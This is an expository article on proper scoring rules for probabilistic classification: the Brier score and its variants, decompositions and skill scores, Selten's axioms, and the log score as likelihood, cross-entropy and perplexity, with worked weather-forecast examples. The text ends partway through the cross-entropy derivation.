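# The Brier, logarithmic and spherical scores for probabilistic classification

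## Forecasts over classes and what makes a score proper

A probabilistic classifier gives a probability to each of several classes instead of naming just one. For example, a weather forecast might give 50% to sun, 30% to cloud and 20% to rain. A scoring rule, or score for short, is a formula that takes the forecast and the class that occurred and returns a number measuring how good the forecast was.

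The three standard scores are the Brier score, the log score and the spherical score. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the Brier score in 1950 for weather forecasts. The log score goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the spherical score to social science work by Roby in 1964. Under all three, a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating honest probabilities. Many other formulas that look sensible lack this property.

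### The triangle of forecasts

With three classes, a forecast is a list p = (p_1, p_2, p_3) of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. The set of all such lists, called the probability simplex, is an equilateral triangle (with two classes it is a line segment, and with four a tetrahedron). Corner i represents certainty in class i. If the triangle has height 1, then p_i is the distance from the forecast to the side opposite corner i. The forecast (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) is halfway between corner 1 and the opposite side, and slightly closer to corner 2 than to corner 3. A forecast on a side assigns zero probability to the class at the opposite corner.

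The outcome is also a point in the triangle. If class 2 occurs, the outcome vector has a 1 for that class and 0 for the others, giving (0, 1, 0), which is corner 2. So a score compares the forecast, a point in the triangle, with the corner for the class that occurred.

Here every score is a loss, so lower is better. Much of the literature instead treats scores as rewards for the forecaster to maximise, including Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005), Reinhard Selten's 1998 axiomatic characterisation of the quadratic score, and Eric Bickel's 2007 comparison of the three scores. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, most recent work uses losses. Readers moving between the two conventions have to flip the sign of each score and swap "convex" with "concave" and "maximum" with "minimum".

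### Honest forecasts as the best policy

Write S(p, i) for the loss when the forecast is p and class i occurs. If the forecaster believes q, the expected loss of announcing p is

S(p, q) = q_1 S(p, 1) + q_2 S(p, 2) + q_3 S(p, 3).

A score is proper if S(q, q) ≤ S(p, q) for every q and p, so that no other announcement beats the honest one. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when p = q. Strictness matters because a score that always returns the same number is proper, as Border points out in *Convexity and incentive design*, but useless. Some authors omit "strictly". Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, writes "proper" for strictly proper and "weakly proper" for the looser notion.

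The definition assumes a forecaster who cares only about the expected score. A forecaster who is risk-averse or wants to win a contest may have reason to report probabilities that differ from their beliefs. The property also matters for classifiers, where q is the true distribution of the classes rather than a forecaster's belief. Averaged over enough cases, a strictly proper loss is lowest for the true probabilities, so minimising it is a way to estimate them.

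### Why accuracy and the linear score fail

The most common way to grade a classifier is accuracy, which as a loss is 0 if the class with the highest forecast probability occurs and 1 if it does not. In the triangle, accuracy depends only on which of three regions, meeting at the centre, contains the forecast. Suppose the true distribution is q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Any forecast that gives class 1 the highest probability has an expected loss of 0.5, whether it is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) or (1, 0, 0). No forecast has a lower expected loss, so forecasting q is optimal, but so are many other forecasts. Accuracy is therefore proper but not strictly proper, and it cannot distinguish a careful forecaster from an overconfident one who always favours the same classes.

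The linear score is the probability p_i that the forecaster gave to the class that occurred, or 1 − p_i when written as a loss. It is an obvious attempt to fix accuracy, but it is worse than accuracy even though it uses more of the forecast.

| Forecast p, when q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | Expected loss, accuracy | Expected loss, linear score |
|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), honest | 0.50 | 0.62 |
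| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The honest forecast earns an expected reward of 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, so its expected loss is 0.62. Exaggerating the probability of the most likely class lowers the expected loss, and giving that class a probability of 1 lowers it most. This holds in general because the expected reward, the sum of p_i q_i, is an average of the numbers q_i weighted by the forecast, and it is largest when all the weight is on the largest q_i. With two classes, a meteorologist who believes the chance of rain is 51% minimizes the expected loss by announcing 100%.

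Trained forecasters have also proposed improper scores. Gneiting and Raftery discuss a "probability score" that Wilson, Burrows and Lanzinger proposed in 1999 for weather quantities. It adds up the forecast probability near the observed value. It resembles the linear score and is not proper either.

### Entropy and excess loss

For any proper score, the expected loss splits into two parts:

S(p, q) = S(q, q) + [S(p, q) − S(q, q)].

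The term S(q, q) is the entropy of the score at q, the loss that remains even when the forecast equals the true distribution. The bracket is the excess loss from announcing p when q is true. A score is proper if the excess loss is never negative, and strictly proper if it is also zero only for p = q. Under accuracy, the forecast (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) in the table has an excess loss of 0 even though it differs from q, so accuracy is not strictly proper. Under the linear score, the same forecast has an excess loss of 0.57 − 0.62 = −0.05, so the linear score is not proper.

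*Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (Dawid and Musio, 2014) calls the excess loss the discrepancy or divergence. It writes the belief first and the forecast second, while Gneiting and Raftery write the forecast first. The order matters because swapping the two distributions generally changes the excess loss.

Entropy under a proper score is always concave, meaning that the entropy of a mixture of two distributions is never less than the average of their entropies. To see why, take accuracy as the score and suppose the chance of rain is 90% on half of all days and 10% on the other half. A forecaster who can tell the two kinds of day apart names the wrong weather 10% of the time. One who cannot faces a 50% chance every day and is wrong half the time. The second forecaster has to give the same forecast for both kinds of day, and on neither kind can it beat the forecast made for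 that kind. Similarly, Neyman interprets the excess loss of p under q as the value, in expected score, of new evidence that moves a forecaster from p to q.

### Where proper scores come from

A theorem named after the computer scientist John McCarthy and the statistician Leonard Savage completely describes the proper scores. In 1956, McCarthy considered how to pay a weatherman so that he reveals his actual probabilities. According to Border, the 1956 paper gave no proof, and Hendrickson and Buehler supplied a full one in 1971, the year of Savage's own version. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled that Gleason had found an error in the case of two weathers, and that he himself had lost interest by then. Gneiting and Raftery gave the rigorous form for any finite number of classes.

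Two classes are enough to show the idea, which is easier to see with rewards. A forecaster reports a probability r of rain. G is a strictly convex curve over the interval from 0 to 1, which means that between any two of its points it lies below the straight line joining them. The tangent to G at r, extended to both ends of the interval, gives the rewards. Its height at 1 is the reward if it rains, and its height at 0 is the reward if it stays dry.

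A forecaster who believes q expects a score equal to the average of those two heights, weighted by q and 1 − q, which is the height at q of the tangent drawn at r. The tangent touches the curve at r and lies below it everywhere else, so the forecaster's expected score is highest when r = q. For any other report, the excess loss is the vertical gap at q between the curve and the tangent.

Any strictly convex curve gives a proper score. One example is G(r) = r³, where r is the reported probability of rain. The tangent at r gives a score of 3r² − 2r³ if it rains and −2r³ if it stays dry. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 50% and reports 50% scores 0.5 or −0.25, for an expected score of 0.125. Reporting 70% instead gives 0.784 or −0.686, which lowers the expected score by 0.076, to 0.049.

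Conversely, every proper score comes from a convex curve, and *Proper Scoring Rules and Prediction Markets* (Waggoner, 2017) gives a short argument. For a fixed report, the expected reward is a straight line as a function of the belief. At every belief, the line for the honest report is the highest. The honest forecaster's expected reward is therefore the upper edge of a family of straight lines, which is always convex, and each line touches that edge where the belief equals the report.

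With three classes the axis becomes the triangle, the curve becomes a bowl above it, and the tangent line becomes a tangent plane. The heights of the plane above the three corners are the three rewards. In losses, with e for the outcome vector of class i and G'_j(p) for the slope of the bowl in direction j, the formula is

S(p, i) = −G(p) − Σ_j G'_j(p) (e_j − p_j).

The theorem says that a regular score is proper exactly when it has this form for some convex G, and strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex. The entropy of the score is −G. The excess loss is the gap between bowl and plane,

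G(q) − G(p) − Σ_j G'_j(p) (q_j − p_j),

which mathematicians call a Bregman divergence when G is smooth. "Regular" means that losses are finite, except that a forecast may suffer an infinite loss when a class to which it gave probability 0 occurs. The log score needs that exception. Waggoner later treated these infinities in full, in *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (2021).

For accuracy, the honest forecaster's expected reward is the largest of the q_j, and its graph consists of three flat faces that meet along creases. All forecasts on one face share a tangent plane, so they receive the same scores. (On a crease, many planes touch the graph, and the theorem allows any of them.) For the linear score, the graph of the honest forecaster's expected reward, the sum of the q_j², is a suitable bowl, but the score uses the wrong planes. The plane for report p meets the bowl at p with half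 the slope of the tangent plane, so it cuts into the bowl instead of resting beneath it, except at the centre of the triangle, where the bowl is level. Replacing these planes with the bowl's true tangent planes gives the Brier score, up to a constant.

Dawid and Musio also describe how to derive a proper score from almost any decision problem. The score is the loss that results from taking the action that would be best if the forecast were true. It is proper because forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting the probabilities they believe. It is strictly proper only if different beliefs always call for different actions. Accuracy, the score for the problem of naming one class, is proper but not strictly proper, because a wide range of beliefs leads to the same choice of class.

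With two classes, the reward for one outcome nearly fixes the reward for the other. Pruss (2026), in *A simple integral representation of single-event scoring rules*, restates the theorem as a reward of G(p) + (1 − p)G'(p) if the event happens and G(p) − pG'(p) if it does not. The paper then shows that any non-decreasing reward for the case where the event happens has a matching reward for the other case, which is unique up to a constant, apart from some leeway at p = 1. For smooth scores, this is because a small change from the honest report must gain nothing on average, so the slope of one reward determines the slope of the other.

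Many convex functions can be used to build a proper score, and the choice matters when forecasts are wrong. The gap in expected score between a wrong forecast and the true distribution depends on how sharply the function curves between them. Two strictly proper scores can therefore disagree about which of two imperfect forecasts is worse, even though both rank the truth as the best forecast. Waghmare and Ziegel note that even infinite data would not settle that disagreement.

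### Changes of scale

Multiplying a score by a positive constant, or adding a constant, changes neither its propriety nor the ranking of forecasters. If S is strictly proper, so is aS + b for any a > 0, and the same transformation applies to every forecaster's average loss. Authors can therefore use different ranges for the same score, such as 0 to 1 or 0 to 2, and still rank forecasts identically. Adding a term that depends only on the outcome also preserves propriety and rankings, since all forecasters of the same events receive it equally. In the r³ example, adding 1 to the loss on rainy days gives 1 − 3r² + 2r³ for rain and 2r³ for a dry day. A perfect forecast then has zero loss in either case. A fully confident mistake has a loss of 1 if it rains and 2 if it stays dry, so this score, unlike the three standard ones, does not treat the classes alike.

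Adding a constant to every loss changes the percentage comparisons between forecasters but not the differences. For example, adding 1 turns losses of 0.2 and 0.4 into 1.2 and 1.4. The difference is still 0.2, but we can no longer say that one forecaster did "twice as well" as the other.

The constants also have to stay the same whatever the outcome. Meteorologists often report a skill score, which divides a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the improvement a perfect forecast would have made. This divisor depends on the observed weather, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For the Brier skill score with two classes, Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the gain from dishonest forecasts becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

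## The Brier score as squared error

When a formula decides a forecaster's grade, the forecaster may study the formula instead of the weather. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, called this "hedging" or "playing the system". It is often easier to work out how each possible forecast would affect the grade than to work out whether it will rain. Brier's remedy was to ask for probabilities and charge for the squared error in each of them. With e for the outcome vector of class i, the loss is

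S(p, i) = Σ_j (p_j − e_j)²,

and a forecaster's score is the average of these losses over all occasions. The loss is 0 if the forecast gave probability 1 to the class that occurred, and 2 if it gave probability 1 to a class that did not.

Brier gave an example of ten rain forecasts, which score 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who cannot tell one occasion from another does best by forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time, which scores 0.42. Forecasting a long-run average of 20% every time scores 0.44. Knowing that the period is wetter than usual therefore improves the score by 0.02, even for someone who cannot say which days will be wet. Brier added that forecasters who gave only probabilities of zero or one, without the skill to justify them, would soon find they were fooling only themselves.

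The Weather Bureau had been trying the score for several months on six-hour rain forecasts. The score met some criticism at first, most of which Brier attributed to misunderstanding, or to disappointment at how rarely the forecasters could predict rain with any confidence.

### Three versions of the score

Three different formulas go by the name "Brier score".

| Version | Formula | Range | To get the sum over classes |
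|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over classes | Σ_j (p_j − e_j)² | 0 to 2 | |
| One probability for a yes/no event | (r − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not | 0 to 1 | multiply by 2 |
| Mean over n classes | (1/n) Σ_j (p_j − e_j)² | 0 to 2/n | multiply by n |

The second row has a factor of 2 because, with two classes, the squared error on "rain" equals the squared error on "no rain". If the forecast is 70% and it rains, the yes/no version gives 0.3² = 0.09, while the sum over both classes counts that error twice, giving 0.18. Brier's 0.19 would be 0.095 in the yes/no version, which is now the usual one for two-class events.

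The mean and the yes/no version are equal with two classes but differ with three. When class 1 occurs, the forecast (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) has a loss of 0.14 under the sum and about 0.047 under the mean. Some authors halve the sum for any number of classes, which would make the loss 0.07. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) does this for football matches that end in a win, draw or loss. The function *brier_score_loss* in scikit-learn, a popular Python library, halves the score by default for two classes but not for more. Since version 1.7, an option lets the user choose whether to halve it.

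These changes of scale don't affect rankings, but they cause problems when someone combines the score with another number. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (Ahmadian, 2026) examines a published method that adds a fixed penalty to the Brier score of every misclassified forecast, so that no wrong classification can score better than a right one. With the sum over classes, the published penalty is 4 times as large as necessary for three classes and 2.11 times as large as necessary for twenty. The released code adds the same penalty to the mean over classes, where it is tens to hundreds of times as large as necessary.

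From here on, "Brier score" means the sum over classes. We note when an example gives a single probability for a yes/no event.

### Excess loss and entropy

Multiplying out the squares gives a shorter formula. The class that occurred contributes (1 − p_i)² = 1 − 2p_i + p_i², and every other class contributes p_j². Together that makes

S(p, i) = 1 − 2p_i + ||p||².

The middle term is twice the linear score from the previous section. The last term penalizes concentrated forecasts and is the same whichever class occurs. With three classes, it ranges from 1/3 for a uniform forecast to 1 for certainty. This penalty removes the incentive to exaggerate. Under q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), moving from the honest forecast to (1, 0, 0) raises the expected value of 2p_i from 0.76 to 1, but it raises the penalty from 0.38 to 1. Because the penalty includes every class, the loss also depends on how the forecaster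 spread the remaining probability over the classes that did not occur.

To find the expected loss under q, replace p_i with its average, Σ_j p_j q_j. Adding and subtracting ||q||² then completes the square:

S(p, q) = 1 − 2 Σ_j p_j q_j + ||p||² = (1 − ||q||²) + ||p − q||².

The first part does not depend on the forecast, and the second is zero only when p = q. So the score is strictly proper, with entropy 1 − ||q||² and excess loss ||p − q||². Brier had already found the entropy, as the best score a forecaster can get by making the same forecast every time.

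| Forecast | Loss if class 1 occurs | If class 2 occurs | If class 3 occurs | Expected loss under q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), honest | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.14 | 1.14 | 1.34 | 0.68 |

The overconfident forecast scores 0.24 better when class 1 occurs, which is half the time, and 0.36 worse otherwise, so on average it scores 0.06 worse. The formula gives the same figure, since 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.06.

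In the triangle of forecasts, ||p − q||² is the squared straight-line distance from p to q, on a scale where two corners are √2 apart. All forecasts with the same excess loss therefore lie on a circle around the true distribution, and a forecast closer to the truth always has a lower expected loss. The error's location in the triangle makes no difference, so forecasting 60% when the truth is 50% adds the same expected loss as forecasting 11% when the truth is 1%. Whether this is a virtue depends on what the forecasts are for, and the argument over Selten's axioms below concerns a closely related point.

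### What the mean squared error averages

The Brier score is often described as the mean squared error of a forecast. It compares a predicted probability with an outcome, which is always 0 or 1, whereas a mean squared error in statistics usually compares an estimate with the true value. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, suspects that the shared formula causes much of the confusion about the score in medical research.

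The two errors are related in a simple way. Take a yes/no event with true probability q, forecast r and outcome y. The gap r − y is the sum of r − q, the forecaster's mistake, and q − y, the luck of the draw. Squaring the sum produces a cross term, but y equals q on average, so the cross term averages to zero. What remains is

expected (r − y)² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

The left side is the error against outcomes, which anyone can compute from a record of forecasts. The first term on the right is the error against the true probability, which is usually what people want to know. The second is the variance of the outcome, summed over the classes when there are several. For q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the variances are 0.25, 0.21 and 0.16, which add up to 0.62, the entropy from the table above.

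No forecaster can remove this variance, but its size depends on what the forecaster can know. In the earlier example, the chance of rain is 90% on half of all days and 10% on the rest. In the yes/no version, a forecaster who can tell the two kinds of day apart has an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. One who cannot should always announce 50%, and has an expected loss of 0.25. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) uses these numbers to split the second forecaster's loss into three parts: 0 for miscalibration, 0.16 for lost information and 0.09 for the variance that remains even with the information. With a better instrument, part of the 0.09 might also turn out to be lost information, because variance is irreducible only relative to the data available.

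### Common misreadings

Hoessly lists five misconceptions found in clinical research, most of which come from forgetting the variance term. All figures here are for the yes/no version of the score.

A model that predicts every patient's true risk exactly can still have a Brier score well above 0. Hoessly simulated patients whose true risks were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and scored predictions that matched those risks. The median Brier score was 0.167. With 300 patients, 95% of the simulated scores fell between 0.144 and 0.190. A model scores 0 only if it predicts 0% or 100% for every patient and is right each time. In medicine, such a score suggests overfitting or a mistake in the data.

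A model with a lower Brier score isn't necessarily better than one scored on different data. About 7% of the people in one of Hoessly's datasets had osteoporosis, and about 26% in another smoked. Predictions of osteoporosis that were all 10 percentage points too high had a median score of 0.064, while predictions of smoking that matched the true probabilities had a median of 0.168. The osteoporosis score was lower despite the bias because the rarer outcome has less variance.

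Brier scores from two populations may not be comparable even when the base rates match. Both populations can have an average risk of 50%, with individual risks spread widely in one and bunched near 50% in the other. In the simulations, predictions with random errors of up to 20 percentage points scored 0.179 in a population with widely spread risks, better than the 0.200 scored by predictions equal to the true risks in a population with bunched risks. Scores are directly comparable only when they are for the same cases, and even then the worse model can score better by chance when there are few cases.

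A model can be good even if its Brier score is no better than that of predicting the base rate for everyone. If all the patients have similar risks, a model that predicts each patient's true risk scores about the same as the base rate, and can even score worse. When Hoessly drew the true risks of 300 patients from between 0% and 20%, predicting those true risks scored worse than predicting the observed base rate in about 6% of the simulations.

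A low Brier score does not guarantee calibration either. Hoessly compared predictions that were always 10 percentage points too high with predictions that were randomly 10 points too high or too low. Both sets had a median score of 0.176, against 0.166 for predictions equal to the true probabilities. But the average prediction in the first set exceeded the observed frequency by 9.5 points (not 10, because no prediction can exceed 100%), while in the second set it matched the observed frequency. To see what is wrong with a set of forecasts, one has to split the score into its components.

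### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

Brier compared forecast probabilities with observed frequencies in a series of 85 forecasts, and found that rain followed only about half of those that gave it a probability of 80% or more. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to divide the Brier score so that such errors appear as a separate term.

Suppose a forecaster announces an 80% chance of rain on five days, and it rains on three of them. On five other days the forecast is 20%, and it rains on one. The average loss under the yes/no version of the Brier score is 0.22. We can split this loss by grouping the days by forecast and comparing three numbers for each group: the forecast, the frequency of rain in that group, and the overall frequency of rain, which is 40%.

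- Reliability is the average squared gap between the forecast and the frequency in its group. The gaps are 0.8 − 0.6 and 0.2 − 0.2, so the term is (0.04 + 0)/2 = 0.02. Despite the name, a smaller number is better.
- Resolution is the average squared gap between the frequency in each group and the overall frequency. The gaps are 0.6 − 0.4 and 0.2 − 0.4, so the term is (0.04 + 0.04)/2 = 0.04. A larger number is better, because it means that the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones.
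- Uncertainty is the variance of the outcomes, 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. It depends only on the weather.

The Brier score is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty: 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.22.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives an easier way to see why this works. Each forecast is replaced by the frequency in its group, so 80% becomes 60% and 20% stays as it is. The original forecasts score 0.22, the recalibrated ones score 0.20, and a constant forecast of 40% scores 0.24. Reliability is how much recalibration lowers the score (0.22 − 0.20), and resolution is how much lower the recalibrated forecasts score than the constant one (0.24 − 0.20). Recalibration can remove only the reliability term, so improving resolution requires forecasts that distinguish more kinds of day.

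The split needs enough forecasts in each group. If no two forecasts are the same, each group contains one day, and its frequency is 0 or 1. Recalibration then seems to produce perfect forecasts, and the reliability term equals the entire score. Forecasters usually sort the probabilities into bins to avoid this, but then the three terms no longer add up exactly to the score, because each bin's average replaces the individual forecasts. The result also depends on where the bins begin and end. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) avoids choosing bins by fitting a recalibration curve whose only constraint is that a higher forecast never maps to a lower frequency.

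Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved that every strictly proper score splits in the same way for any finite number of classes, and credited DeGroot and Fienberg with the two-class case in 1982. Uncertainty becomes the score's entropy at the overall frequencies. If the frequencies in each group are taken as the truth, reliability becomes the average excess loss of the forecasts, and resolution becomes the average excess loss of the constant forecast. With the Brier score, the terms are also squared distances, which one can read off a plot of frequencies against forecasts.

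### The Brier skill score

Because a perfect forecast has a Brier score of 0, the skill score from the previous section reduces to 1 − B/B_ref, where B is the forecaster's average score and B_ref is that of the reference forecast, usually the base rate. The skill score is 1 for a perfect forecaster and 0 for one who matches the reference. In the rain example it is 1 − 0.22/0.24, or about 0.08, which equals resolution minus reliability, divided by uncertainty. It is positive because separating the days lowers the Brier score by more than overstating the chance of rain raises it.

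The skill score stays proper if B_ref is a constant. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, note that this holds when both the base rate and the long-run score of forecasting it come from other data.

The incentive to misreport is strongest when the skill score divides by the reference forecast's loss on a single day. Suppose the reference forecast is a 20% chance of rain. Its loss is 0.64 if it rains and 0.04 if it stays dry, so dividing by that loss makes an error on a dry day count sixteen times as much as the same error on a rainy day. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 50% does best to announce 1/17, or about 6%. The expected skill is then 0.26, compared with −2.32 for the honest forecast. If the reference were 50%, its loss would be 0.25 either way, and the forecaster would again do best to announce the probability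 they believe.

Averaging over many days before dividing removes most of this incentive, because no single outcome then changes the divisor much. Murphy found that this pooled version is approximately strictly proper with about 100 or more forecasts, so its impropriety has little practical effect on a large test set.

MacKay points out that dividing by the baseline, which is meant to make skill scores comparable between places, also rescales the penalty for mistakes. In the yes/no version, an error of 10 percentage points adds 0.01 to the score everywhere. That is 4% of the baseline where it rains on half of all days, but 11% where it rains on one day in ten, so the same error counts almost three times as much in the drier place. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from events with different frequencies.

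Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, objects that a skill of 1 would require knowing the outcome in advance, so the scale measures progress toward a score no forecaster can reach. The skill score is also biased in small samples because it is a ratio. In Wheatcroft's example, two equally good systems forecast a quantity, and their errors are independent. With ten forecasts from each, the expected skill of one relative to the other is −0.25 when it should be 0. The difference between the two average scores has no such bias, and Wheatcroft recommends reporting it instead.

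Even the zero of the scale is partly a convention. One might want every forecaster who always gives the same probability to get the same expected score, since none of them shows any skill. Jolliffe and Stephenson proved that no proper score can do this if it averages a separate loss for each forecast. The Brier score fails because a constant forecast's excess loss grows with its distance from the base rate.

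### Selten's axioms

Squared error is easy to work with, but any strictly convex function gives a strictly proper score, and ease is a weak reason to prefer one of them. In 1998 the economist Reinhard Selten gave a stronger one. Selten wanted to compare theories that assign probabilities to the results of experiments, and proposed four axioms for the score. In terms of losses, they are:

1. Symmetry. Relabelling the classes does not change the loss.
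2. Elongational invariance. Adding a class with probability 0 does not change the loss.
3. Incentive compatibility. The score is strictly proper.
4. Neutrality. The excess loss of p when q is true equals the excess loss of q when p is true.

Selten proved that the Brier score is the only score that satisfies all four axioms, up to a positive scale factor and an additive constant. The second axiom already rules out averaging the squared errors over classes, because an extra class changes the divisor. The log and spherical scores satisfy the first three axioms and fail only the fourth, neutrality.

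To see how, take two classes and the convex curve G from the McCarthy–Savage theorem. The excess loss of forecast r when the truth is s is G(s) − G(r) − G'(r)(s − r). Setting this equal to the same expression with r and s exchanged, and rearranging, gives

G(s) − G(r) = (s − r) × [G'(r) + G'(s)]/2.

Between any two points r and s, the rise of the curve G must equal the horizontal distance times the average of the slopes at r and s. If G is smooth, differentiating this equation once with respect to s and once with respect to r gives G''(r) = G''(s). G therefore has constant curvature, so it is quadratic and the excess loss is a multiple of (r − s)². Gneiting and Raftery credit this two-class result to Savage (1971).

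With more classes, the same calculation shows that the excess loss is a quadratic function of p − q. Symmetry makes every class count equally, so the function must be a constant multiple of ||p − q||². Elongational invariance makes that constant the same for any number of classes.

The curve G(r) = r³ from the previous section gives a score that is not neutral. Announcing 70% when the true probability is 50% worsens the expected score by 0.076, while announcing 50% when the true probability is 70% worsens it by 0.068.

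Selten's case for the Brier score depends on the case for neutrality. He argues that when two theories disagree and nobody knows which is right, a score that penalizes one more than the other for being wrong is prejudiced. This argument has some force for comparing theories, where the two distributions start out as equals, but less when one distribution is the truth and the other is a forecast that someone will act on. If a flood has a 10% chance and the forecast is 0, people may take no precautions. If a flood is impossible and the forecast is 10%, they waste some sandbags. Neutrality requires the same penalty for both errors, and the Brier score gives each a penalty of 0.02. Selten accepted this, and thought the log score's infinite penalty for the first error unreasonable.

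Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, makes a similar criticism. Suppose an event has a 10% chance, and one forecast is 0 while the other is 25%. In the yes/no version the expected losses are 0.10 and 0.1125, so the forecast of 0 scores better, although many users would prefer the forecast of 25%. The ranking is right for some of these users, though. The forecast of 0 leads to the wrong decision for people who would take precautions at a risk below 10%, and the forecast of 25% does so for people whose threshold lies between 10% and 25%. The Brier score gives equal weight to all thresholds from 0 to 1, as Dimitriadis and colleagues explain, and the second range is wider. If precautions are cheap and the event is a disaster, most of the thresholds that matter are low, and equal weights are the wrong choice.

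For such events MacKay suggests abandoning symmetry as well. An earthquake forecaster who announces probability r could receive 1 − r every time, plus the logarithm of r (a negative number) if an earthquake happens. This rule is strictly proper but far from neutral. Announcing 0.1% when the true chance is 10% lowers the expected score by 0.36, while announcing 10% when the true chance is 0.1% lowers it by 0.09.

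## The log score, likelihood and cross-entropy

The log score depends only on the probability that the forecast gave to the class that occurred:

S(p, i) = −ln p_i.

The log loss is 0 if the forecast gave the observed class a probability of 1, 0.693 if it gave 0.5, and 2.303 if it gave 0.1. The loss grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. Halving the probability always adds 0.693, whether it drops from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.002 to 0.001, because the log score depends on ratios between probabilities, whereas the Brier score depends on differences.

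Good wanted the log score to encourage people to make accurate probability estimates, and mentioned a connection with information theory in 1952. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, calls the score Ignorance, another common name for it. Du recommends including it in every forecast evaluation because its values, unlike those of other strictly proper scores, have a direct meaning in terms of probabilities and bits of information.

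### Likelihood

Suppose a forecaster gave probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.5 to the weather that occurred on three successive days. The log scores are 0.357, 1.609 and 0.693, which add up to 2.659. Logarithms turn products into sums, so this total equals −ln(0.7 × 0.2 × 0.5), or −ln 0.07. The product, 0.07, is the likelihood, which is the probability the forecaster gave to the whole three-day record.

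*Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) gives this reading but assumes that the outcomes are independent. The reading also holds for dependent outcomes if each forecast takes the earlier outcomes into account, because the probability of rain on both Monday and Tuesday is the probability of rain on Monday times the probability of rain on Tuesday given rain on Monday.

Minimising the total log score over a data set therefore means choosing the model that gives the data the highest probability. This is maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a statistical model. In Brier's example it rained on three of ten occasions. If the forecast probability of rain is always r, the likelihood is r³(1 − r)⁷. This is highest at r = 0.3, where the average log score is 0.611.

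The Brier score also picks 0.3 here. With a single probability to choose, every strictly proper score picks the observed frequency. The scores can pick different models when no available model matches all the observed frequencies. Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry (2012), in *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces*, treat maximum likelihood as one case of a general method, minimising the total of any proper score. Under suitable smoothness conditions, the estimates approach the true parameters as the amount of data grows.

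### Code length and perplexity

If half of all days are sunny, a quarter cloudy and a quarter rainy, a weather station can transmit its daily record in binary by sending 0 for sun, 10 for cloud and 11 for rain. More common weather gets a shorter code, and the code lengths of 1, 2 and 2 bits equal −log₂ of the three probabilities. Painsky and Wornell (2018), in *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss*, describe −log₂ p_i as the ideal code length for outcome i. When the probabilities are not powers of one half, no code for single days has exactly these lengths, but codes for long blocks of days can come arbitrarily close.

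Changing the base of the logarithm from e to 2 divides the score by 0.693 and leaves rankings unchanged. The excess loss is then the average number of extra bits the station uses each day because its code was designed for the wrong probabilities. When the true distribution is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), a code designed for it uses 1.485 bits a day on average. A code designed for (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) uses 1.618, or about 133 extra bits over 1,000 days.

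McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, interprets the same quantity as the information a forecaster gains from the outcome, which is small if the forecaster was already well informed. Finding a number between 1 and 1,024 takes ten yes/no questions, each of which halves the candidates and supplies one bit. Likewise, a forecaster who gave rain a probability of 1/4 gains 2 bits on seeing rain, because the probability of rain has doubled twice, from 1/4 to 1. If the day is dry, the forecaster gains only 0.415 bits.

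Researchers who train language models often report perplexity, the exponential of the average log score. In the weather example, the honest forecast has an expected log score of 1.030 and a perplexity of 2.80, while the overconfident forecast (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) has a perplexity of 3.07. The overconfident forecast does worse than a uniform forecast over the three classes, which has a perplexity of 3.

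A language model forecasts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. If its perplexity is 10, its average log score is the same as that of a forecast giving equal probability to each of ten tokens. Perplexity depends on how the model divides the text into tokens. Two models may each have a total log score of 2,000 on the same document, but if one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, their perplexities are 7.4 and 12.2. Comparing the total log scores avoids this problem.

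### Cross-entropy and excess loss

In machine learning the log score usually goes by the name of cross-entropy loss. Cross-entropy compares a forecast p with a target distribution t:

H(t, p) = −Σ_j t_j ln p_j.

The cross-entropy of a forecast p with a target distribution q is the sum of −q_j ln p_j over all classes j. When q is the true distribution, this is the expected log score of p. For a single labelled example of class i, the target is 1 for class i and 0 for every other class, so the sum reduces to the log score, −ln p_i. Cross-entropy on labelled data is therefore the average log score, and it estimates the cross-entropy with the true distribution.

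Adding and subtracting Σ_j q_j ln q_j splits the expected loss into entropy and excess loss:

−Σ_j q_j ln p_j = −Σ_j q_j ln q_j + Σ_j q_j ln(q_j / p_j).

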